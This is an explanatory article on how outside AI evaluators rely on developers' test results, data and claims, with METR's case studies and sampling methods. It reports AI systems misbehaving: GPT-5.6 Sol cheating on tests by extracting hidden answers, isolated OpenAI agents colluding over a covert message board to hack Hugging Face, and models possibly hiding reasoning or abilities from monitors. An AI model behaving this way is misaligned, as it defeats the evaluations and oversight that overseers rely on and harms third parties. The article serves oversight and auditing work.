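# How third-party AI evaluators rely on developers' test results, data and claims

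## What do outside evaluators take from the developer, and why?

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model, or review evidence about it, and report a conclusion. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Others are nonprofits, such as METR, a Californian research group that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Their readers may be customers, insurers, officials or journalists, who usually can't examine the model directly.

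An attestation is a signed or published statement in which an evaluator vouches for a stated conclusion about a model or developer. Other industries have long used attestations, which are narrowly worded. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, contains an auditor's opinion on the controls around METR's own testing platform. The opinion holds "in all material respects", as of a single day (August 1, 2025), against named criteria and for a restricted set of readers. It is also based on the assumption that another organisation, on which METR's platform depends, applied certain controls of its own.

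In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) concluded that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Part of the support for that conclusion came from OpenAI. This is an example of reliance, which means using information from the developer in a conclusion without having established it independently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a model or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An evaluator can evaluate a model extensively while doing very little verification.

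### Some terms from AI development

To train a model, a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers until it behaves as the developer wants. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment during training. Developers save many checkpoints, and two from the same model can behave differently.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure called the reward function grades the attempts, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. OpenAI says this is how its GPT-5 reasoning models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Before answering, these models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought. Evaluators read it for signs that a model is cheating or holding back. But if the reward function also grades the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent, which is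 why evaluators care so much about how the model was trained.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that the developer defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. A system card is a document the developer publishes about a model, including its test results and safety measures. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" in AI self-improvement.

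### What developers supply

Developers hand over test results, datasets and statements of fact.

METR relied partly on OpenAI's test results when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model's cheating made its own results hard to interpret. METR's main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an upper bound above 11,000) when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regarded none of these figures as robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had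 shared. Those scores came from developer-run tests, which are evaluations that the developer designs or carries out and whose results it passes to the evaluator.

Datasets matter most when evaluators are investigating what a model has already done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the episode on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the dates in scope, and the researchers worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files. Such a dataset can be missing something important even if everything in it is accurate. In their second report to OpenAI, the researchers pointed out gaps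 in the data, and the company invited them back and gave them a broader set.

A representation is a written or spoken statement of fact by the developer to the evaluator. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI stated that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI also made a representation about safeguards, stating that the model performed no security-critical functions inside the company without some human oversight. METR collects many such statements through its assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it asks the developer to confirm. Developers make others in conversation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic made key employees available for interviews, in addition to supplying existing internal documents and written answers.

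### Why evaluators cannot do without it

Outside evaluators rely on developers' test results partly because they have little time. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and OpenAI answered the most critical checklist questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI told METR that the November 7 checkpoint was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. METR did rerun its own tests, but an evaluator on that schedule has little time to repeat the developer's as well.

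More time would not show an evaluator how a model was trained. Evaluators normally send requests to a model and receive its answers through an API, so they see how the finished model behaves but not what the reward function graded or which earlier checkpoints behaved worse. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems. Working independently of the developer does not solve this problem either. Of the fifteen model evaluations METR lists, it marks twelve as partnerships with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission, but downloading a model reveals almost nothing about how its developer trained it.

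Cost also leads evaluators to rely on developers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing credits from developers. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits in six days on site. Its three investigators still had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues expect cost to rise with the level of assurance, since an auditor who takes less for granted has to check more claims directly.

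Secrecy is another reason, and it is partly legitimate, because details of a model's training could help competitors and details of its dangerous abilities could help criminals. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by codename, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to notice a mistake.

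The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, says third-party assessments complement internal safety processes but do not replace them.

### Four ways to stand to a fact

Since evaluators can't avoid relying on the developer for some facts, it matters which facts in an attestation they established themselves, and how. An evaluator may have observed a fact, reperformed the test behind it, corroborated it, or accepted it on the developer's word. These labels apply to individual facts, and one evaluation will usually contain several of them.

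The evaluator observes a fact when its own staff or tools produce the evidence. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 test runs as possible cheating. METR staff read those 27 and judged 14 to be real cheating, so that count did not depend on OpenAI's word.

Reperformance means repeating some or all of a test to see whether it gives the same result. An evaluator might run a developer's benchmark on the same checkpoint and compare scores. This catches mistakes in running or reporting the test but not flaws in its design, because a badly designed test will give the same misleading result again.

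Corroboration is evidence for a developer's claim from a source other than the person or document that made it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, based mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The evaluator METR found the survey too weak for that purpose in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), partly because the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of two pieces of evidence from outside Anthropic. It had its own measurements of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. A second internal Anthropic document would also have counted as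 corroboration, but much weaker, since the same misunderstanding inside the company could affect both documents.

The evaluator accepts the developer's remaining claims without verifying them. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR wrote beneath its table of OpenAI's assurances that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true.

Accepting a developer's claim does little damage unless the claim is load-bearing, meaning that the evaluator's conclusion would change if it were false. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. OpenAI's benchmark scores were consistent with that measurement, and METR's conclusion would probably stand without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's measurement had failed, and its conclusion depended in large part on the same kind of input from OpenAI.

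### Three ways supplied information fails

A developer can give evaluators false information in good faith because it is itself mistaken. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The fault affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. During that period, an employee could have sincerely but wrongly assured an evaluator that training never graded the chain of thought.

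An omission leaves out something the evaluator or reader needed. Anthropic wrote of its 16-person survey that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five had at first given answers other than the lowest one, and one of them still had not directly answered the question after Anthropic followed up. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's summary had counted this missing response as a negative one. METR knew because Anthropic told it in correspondence, so this looks like carelessness rather than concealment. Omissions of this kind are hard to find from outside, because readers could not tell from Anthropic's published sentence that a response was missing.

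Deception is a false or selective statement that the developer intends the evaluator to believe. None of the cases above is an example, but current methods would struggle to detect one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out significant deception. They place the best of current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An attestation today can therefore offer some protection against error and omission, but the evaluator has to assume that the developer is not lying.

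### Model M

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator attests that "Model M is below the developer's threshold for automating AI research." The evaluator had two weeks of API access to one checkpoint and ran its own software tasks. The developer supplied the model's scores on an internal research benchmark, selected transcripts of its staff working with the model, and written answers about training, including an assurance that nothing in training had taught the model to hide its abilities.

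| Words | What they rest on | How the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| "Model M" | The tested checkpoint is the one the developer releases | Accepted |
| "is" | No later training or new tools have made the model more capable | Accepted, and only up to the date of the statement |
| "below" | The model scored too low, and was showing its full ability | Scores observed on the evaluator's tasks, accepted on the internal benchmark; full ability largely accepted |
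| "the developer's threshold" | The developer's definition, and its reading of any vague terms | Definition read directly; interpretation accepted |
| "for automating AI research" | Results on test tasks carry over to real research | Weakly corroborated by transcripts that the developer chose |

The threshold clause is easy to overlook. OpenAI publicly claimed that the GPT-5.6 models fall short of "High" in AI self-improvement, while METR's conclusion concerned "Critical", the more extreme level. Both statements could be true, but METR's does not support OpenAI's. The last clause is also easy to misread. METR objected to Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 on the grounds that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. Such a model could fall below a threshold for automation and still create the danger that the threshold was meant to identify.

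The results determine which of the developer's claims the evaluator's conclusion depends on. If Model M failed the evaluator's own tasks by a wide margin, the conclusion would hold even if the developer's internal benchmark scores were somewhat wrong. But it would still depend on the developer's assurance that the model isn't hiding abilities, because a model that had learned to hide them would also fail by a wide margin.

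## Can an evaluator rely on tests the developer ran?

An evaluator can rely on a developer-run test if the evaluator knows which errors it has ruled out and whether any of the remaining errors would change its conclusion. Suppose the developer of Model M reports that the model solved 30% of the tasks in an internal research benchmark. That figure might be wrong because someone miscounted, the model refused tasks it could have done, or the model cheated. It might also be correct but uninformative, if the tasks don't resemble real research. The evaluator would need more than one check to find all of these problems.

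| What the evaluator does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the protocol (the written plan of the test) | Unsuitable tasks, weak attempts to draw out the model's ability, a vague pass mark | Departures from the plan, mistakes in scoring |
| Inspects raw transcripts | Cheating, refusals, broken tasks | Problems in runs it did not receive |
| Recomputes the score | Arithmetic mistakes, miscounted or missing answers | Mistakes in the results it starts from |
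| Reruns a sample of the tasks | Scores that don't reproduce, settings the developer didn't report | Flaws in the design, which the rerun repeats |
| Runs a different test of the same ability | Flaws peculiar to the developer's test | Problems common to both tests, such as a model hiding its ability |

### Reviewing the method: gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. It tested whether a malicious actor could get the model to the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity by fine-tuning it, meaning training it further on chosen data. OpenAI ran this attack itself and asked outsiders to criticise its method. METR was one of the reviewers and published an account that October (METR, 2025).

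OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini. OpenAI later ran the experiments on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, in light of the reviewers' comments, so METR learned about those experiments from the published paper and from OpenAI.

OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, proposed additional tests or better elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and not the single suggestion about safeguards. METR classed one more as partly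 addressed, which probably explains the difference. The reviewers therefore had more influence over how OpenAI elicited the model's abilities than over which abilities it tested.

Some of the changes mattered. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which involves finding errors in laboratory procedures, so a model's score on that benchmark could decide whether OpenAI treated it as High. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the benchmark, which made the simulated attack stronger. METR had asked how often the model refused to answer before and after fine-tuning, because a score doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. OpenAI's paper included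 results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

METR learned much less about the criteria for calling a model High. When it asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR also wrote a passage on how the published paper differed from the earlier draft on this subject, but removed it because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

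METR could therefore vouch for improvements to the experiment, but it couldn't say what result would have led OpenAI to call the model High. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and released it.

### Transcripts and the choice of scoring rule: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a score can depend on a decision that readers never see. METR ran the tests itself and had access to all the transcripts and the model's raw chain of thought. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

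Once the cheating was found, it was still unclear how to score it. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, the curve gives a success probability of 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the probability is one half, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

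| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. Results on those tasks are the best evidence of where a model's success starts to fall, and without them very different values of *h* fit the remaining results about equally well.

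Each way of scoring cheating also has a bias. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with completing a long task when it may only have found a bug. Understatement is the more serious error for an evaluator trying to show that a model is *not* dangerous, so METR's standard figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the least cautious of the three for this purpose.

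Any benchmark score that a developer supplies depends on the same decision about how to count cheating. METR fell back partly on scores from OpenAI, but its published account doesn't name the benchmarks or describe how OpenAI treated cheating on them. If OpenAI counted successful cheating as success, the scores were probably too high, and the conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other models is better supported than it looks. If OpenAI counted cheating as failure, the scores may have been too low. An evaluator can't tell which from the final scores alone, but it could calculate the scores both ways if it had the transcripts.

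### Recounting a survey: Anthropic's February report

A developer's survey of its own staff is also a developer-run test. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

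METR reviewed the argument between March and April. Besides the public report, it had an internal review of that report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster research, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

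METR rated the miscount a significant issue but not a critical one, since it did not overturn the report's conclusion. The larger problems were in the survey's design, which a recount would not have revealed. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling a dangerous level of capability in or out. The key question was in a table whose heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought both could nudge people towards low answers. Its own experiments on programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical that people accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

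Anthropic then contacted the five people whose first answers implied higher risk. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but if several people misread the question, some of the other eleven may have misread it too, and their mistakes could have made the risk look smaller. Because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, it could correct only the errors that made the risk look larger. METR saw no reason to suspect strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

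METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on. METR also published a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, but it advised readers to use the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it.

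### Public wording and private figures: Anthropic's August report

By August 2026 the question had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a developer reaches the threshold when its rate of progress is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

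In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and it considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

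The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's central estimate, but it was misleading because the measurement was too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2. In METR's separate assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, the confidence interval around a similar estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic gave readers some warning, as SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers could still have thought there was a comfortable margin.

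In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could reach the second conclusion because it had the private report and extensive other data from inside Anthropic.

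Other METR researchers reviewed a different section of the same August report with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". An evaluator in that position can judge whether the argument follows from the stated evidence but can't check the evidence.

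Even in the better-informed review, METR recalculated a figure from Anthropic's measurements rather than taking its own. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. If Anthropic had measured the indicator badly, METR's figure of 1.97 would contain the same error. Financial auditors face a similar problem, and their rules require them to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces before using it.

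### Running the test again

Rerunning a test can reveal conditions that the developer never wrote down. The website Nexairi describes how the researcher Borislav Mavrin tried to reproduce OpenAI's published score for gpt-oss-20b on a benchmark of programming tasks. The model called tools it had learned during training, even when nobody had told it that any were available. This behaviour affected the results, and OpenAI had not documented it. Once Mavrin had worked it out, the model scored 60.4%, against OpenAI's published 60.7%.

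That is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score honestly and ran the test competently, but not that the benchmark measures programming ability well. If the model had seen some of the problems in training, for instance, both scores would be inflated by about the same amount.

Mavrin could do this because anyone can download gpt-oss-20b. With a closed model, an evaluator depends on the developer for the right checkpoint, tools and settings, so if a rerun doesn't reproduce the developer's score, it is hard to tell whether the score is wrong or the evaluator set the test up differently.

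The result of a small rerun also depends heavily on chance. If the evaluator of Model M repeats 50 randomly chosen tasks and the true success rate is 30%, its result will usually fall between 17% and 43%. A rerun of this size is enough to expose a developer that reported 30% for a model that really scores 70%, but not one that reported 30% for a model that really scores 38%. Task-by-task results help because the evaluator can look closely at the tasks where the two runs disagree.

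### Running a different test

An evaluator that suspects the developer's test is badly designed needs a test of its own. By the February review, METR had already used its own software tasks to estimate the time horizon of Opus 4.6, and the flaws in Anthropic's survey could not affect that estimate.

METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol failed. METR then reasoned that OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend both pointed to a model not significantly beyond the existing state of the art, and that such a model could not fully automate AI research. The trend is the weak part of this argument, because an evaluator tests a new model partly to find out whether it has departed from the trend, and evidence about earlier models can show only that a sudden jump would be unusual. OpenAI's scores were the evidence about Sol itself, so the argument depended on them more than their brief mention suggests.

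METR had been in a similar position in February 2025, when it thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was unlikely to pose large risks (METR, 2025). It based this mainly on its general understanding of what models could and couldn't do, and did not consider its own tests, or the results OpenAI had shared, sufficient by themselves. That understanding was a reasonable basis when models were far from dangerous, but it becomes a weaker one as they get closer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

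A different test can also mislead if it is worse than the developer's. The developer usually knows more about getting good performance from its model. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding software for Sol. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts can also change how often a model cheats. When an evaluator's score is lower than the developer's, poor elicitation is often a more likely explanation than exaggeration by the developer.

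### Should outsiders review the method or run the test?

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues that it is sometimes better for outsiders to review a test's method than to run the test themselves. It gives the gpt-oss experiments as an example, because they required large-scale training, infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. OpenAI hopes to use the approach in other areas where outsiders can't practically run an evaluation or where no external evaluation exists.

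This argument is strong for worst-case tests. An evaluator with little computing power would have run a weak attack on gpt-oss and might have wrongly concluded that nobody could make the model dangerous. An attack that OpenAI designed and its critics strengthened gives better evidence. Running a separate test also doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, anything an evaluator obtains from an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing it.

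The argument against relying on a developer's tests is that the reviewer inherits the developer's choices. OpenAI chose which attackers to consider, which kinds of recommendation it would accept and the deadline, and it did not share the thresholds. Anthropic made a comparable choice in February when it treated AI research as an early indicator for every dangerous field of science. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Reviewers can object to these choices, but the developer decides whether to act on the objection.

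On balance, method review works well when the main worry is that the developer's test was too weak, because outsiders can suggest improvements and the developer has the means to make them. It works badly when the worry is how the developer will interpret the result. For example, OpenAI had not disclosed its thresholds, and more computing power would not have solved that problem for METR.

That second problem is fairly easy to fix. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Because new benchmarks keep appearing, it also proposes a compromise in which developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share the new ones with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them. If the developer of Model M had committed in advance to treating 60% as the danger level, an evaluator who had read the transcripts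 could treat a score of 30% as evidence that the model was below that level, even allowing for sizeable errors. Without that commitment, even an evaluator who confirmed the score exactly would have only the developer's word that it was low enough.

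## What can be concluded from data the developer selected?

A dataset is accurate if every record in it is genuine and correct, and complete if it contains everything relevant to the question. An evaluator could read every transcript that Model M's developer selected and confirm that each session took place, but still not know whether the developer had left out sessions in which the model did a week of research by itself.

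Reading the transcripts more carefully won't do much to reveal what the developer left out. Evaluators occasionally find signs of missing data, such as a gap in a numbered series or a reply to a message that isn't there. But if the developer left out whole sessions, the ones it supplied may contain no trace of them.

How much the developer's selection matters depends on the claim. One genuine transcript can prove that a model once did something, but selected transcripts can't prove that it never did something else or show how often it succeeds. If the developer supplies 50 transcripts and the model fails in 45 of them, the 10% success rate may reflect the developer's choices more than the model's ability. Safety claims are mostly about what a model never or rarely does, so they depend heavily on how complete the data is.

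### Starting from a different list

To test whether a dataset is complete, an evaluator has to pick items from another source that should mention the same events, then look for each one in the dataset. For Model M, that source might be computing bills that list every session. The evaluator would look for each billed session among the transcripts to see whether any were missing. Starting with the transcripts and looking them up in the bills would test only accuracy, meaning whether the supplied sessions were real.

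An evaluator will rarely have time to trace every item, so it takes a random sample. Suppose a share *m* of the billed sessions is missing from the dataset. The chance that one randomly chosen session is present is 1 − *m*, and the chance that *n* of them are all present is about (1 − *m*)^*n*. If *m* is large, finding all of them would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *m* that would produce such a lucky sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the missing share:

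*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For example, an evaluator that traces 100 random sessions and finds all of them can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of sessions are missing. With 20 sessions the bound is about 14%, and with 300 it is about 1%.

This bound applies only to the number of missing items, not their importance. Suppose Model M sabotaged an experiment in five sessions out of 70,000, and the developer removed only those five. A random sample of 100 would include one of them less than 1% of the time.

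The bound also fails if the developer chose the list that the evaluator samples from. Suppose the developer deleted the same 4,000 of 10,000 sessions from both the transcripts and the bills. The evaluator would sample 100 of the 6,000 sessions left in the bills, find them all in the transcripts, and calculate that at most 3% were missing, when 40% were. A larger sample would make the wrong answer look more precise. The evaluator therefore needs a list that the developer could not easily have edited to match the dataset, ideally one that somebody else keeps for another purpose.

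### How OpenAI chose the evidence

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face hacking published a detailed history of the data they received, which shows how these problems arise in practice. Two of the investigators worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR.

On July 29, 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI stated that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal software store that agents later used as a message board. METR had to accept this claim because checking it was outside the agreed scope. The end date had better support, since OpenAI stated that the last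 meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access that day, and the transcripts were consistent with this.

The selected dates left out a lot of relevant activity. Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts in stages, over three visits.

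| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Later estimate of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Keyword search for signs of the intrusion | Roughly 30% of attack-related activity |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | As above | As above |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 more, for about 1,300 in all after overlaps | Search for agents that had used the main message board | A bit over 90% of activity on that board |

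During the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the messages on the main board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first report to OpenAI, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how the company had put the datasets together.

On August 3, the evaluators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for a more complete dataset. They also offered to continue with the data they had, as long as their report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying it would need substantial additional time to reconstruct the full record. During the second visit, OpenAI said it had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

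OpenAI's search was a sensible way to find evidence of the attack quickly, but it could not reliably measure the attack. It could find only agents that had mentioned things OpenAI already knew to look for. It also could not show what share of agents joined the attack, because OpenAI had picked the transcripts for signs of it.

The investigators also started from the message board. They randomly chose 100 messages, identified 15 that related to the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because the search had missed some matches, OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

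With a sample of only 15 messages, six matches are consistent with coverage anywhere from about 16% to 68%. That was still enough to show that the dataset was far from complete. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed the range to about 20% to 30%, without adjusting for missed matches. OpenAI deserves some credit for improving a test that made its own dataset look inadequate.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a text search for the location of the main board, limited to July 7–13. The search found 1,074 transcripts from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule this simple leaves the developer less room for judgement than a list of suspicious keywords, and an outsider can work out what it would miss.

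The additional transcripts changed what the investigators believed. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in agents' messages to mean a stage of a joint project. During the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had assigned work to many others. The earlier messages were genuine, but the investigators had misread them without the surrounding context.

### What the tracing test showed

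METR repeated the test on the final dataset with 100 random messages from July 7–13. This time the search found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, the responsible agent but not the action in six, and neither in one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the dataset contained only a bit over 90% of that activity.

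The second figure is lower because an agent's transcript can be in the dataset with part of it missing. Some transcripts appeared to stop early, and others lost a stretch of activity when the agent's working environment was reset. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had removed about 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, said the public should have answers to several questions, including why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. Resets explain part of that gap without any decision by OpenAI to withhold data, but they don't explain the transcripts that stopped early.

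The investigators failed to trace one of the 100 messages, so the 3% bound from the illustration doesn't apply here. The equivalent calculation for one failure gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages written by agents outside the dataset, which is just enough to support "over 95%". For exact actions, with seven failures, the bound is about 13%. Coverage of the activity itself could have been as low as 87%, though the best single estimate from the sample is 93%.

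Both calculations assume that the tracing contained no errors. AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did the tracing, and other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. One analysis agent overlooked a lot of data while preparing an early figure, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. In this test, missed matches would make coverage look worse than it was, and false matches would make it look better. False matches are easier to check for, because a person can open the transcript at the stated point, which is much quicker than searching 1,300 very long transcripts for a missed match.

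A bigger limitation is that OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the list of messages. The list came from one location in the software store, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store. METR's understanding was consistent with that estimate, but METR had not investigated it carefully. Agents had also exchanged files outside the store.

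The way OpenAI selected the transcripts makes this worse. OpenAI chose most of them because they mentioned the main board, and the investigators then tested them against messages from the same board. If an agent had attacked Hugging Face without ever using that board, OpenAI's broader search would not have found its transcript. None of the agent's messages could have appeared in the sample either, so the missing transcript would not have lowered the coverage figure. METR's scans suggested that other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant communication, but METR mostly scanned transcripts from agents that had used the main board.

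The test is therefore strong evidence that the dataset included nearly all the agents that wrote on the main board. It is weaker evidence about everyone involved in the attack, and almost no evidence about how OpenAI's agents usually behave. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments took part on the board.

Hugging Face's records would have been a better starting point for investigating the attack. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's own account included specific evidence from its systems. An investigator could search OpenAI's transcripts for the agent responsible for each intrusion that Hugging Face recorded. Hugging Face would have missed some activity too, but probably not the same activity missing from OpenAI's data. As the victim, it also had little reason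 to hide what the agents did.

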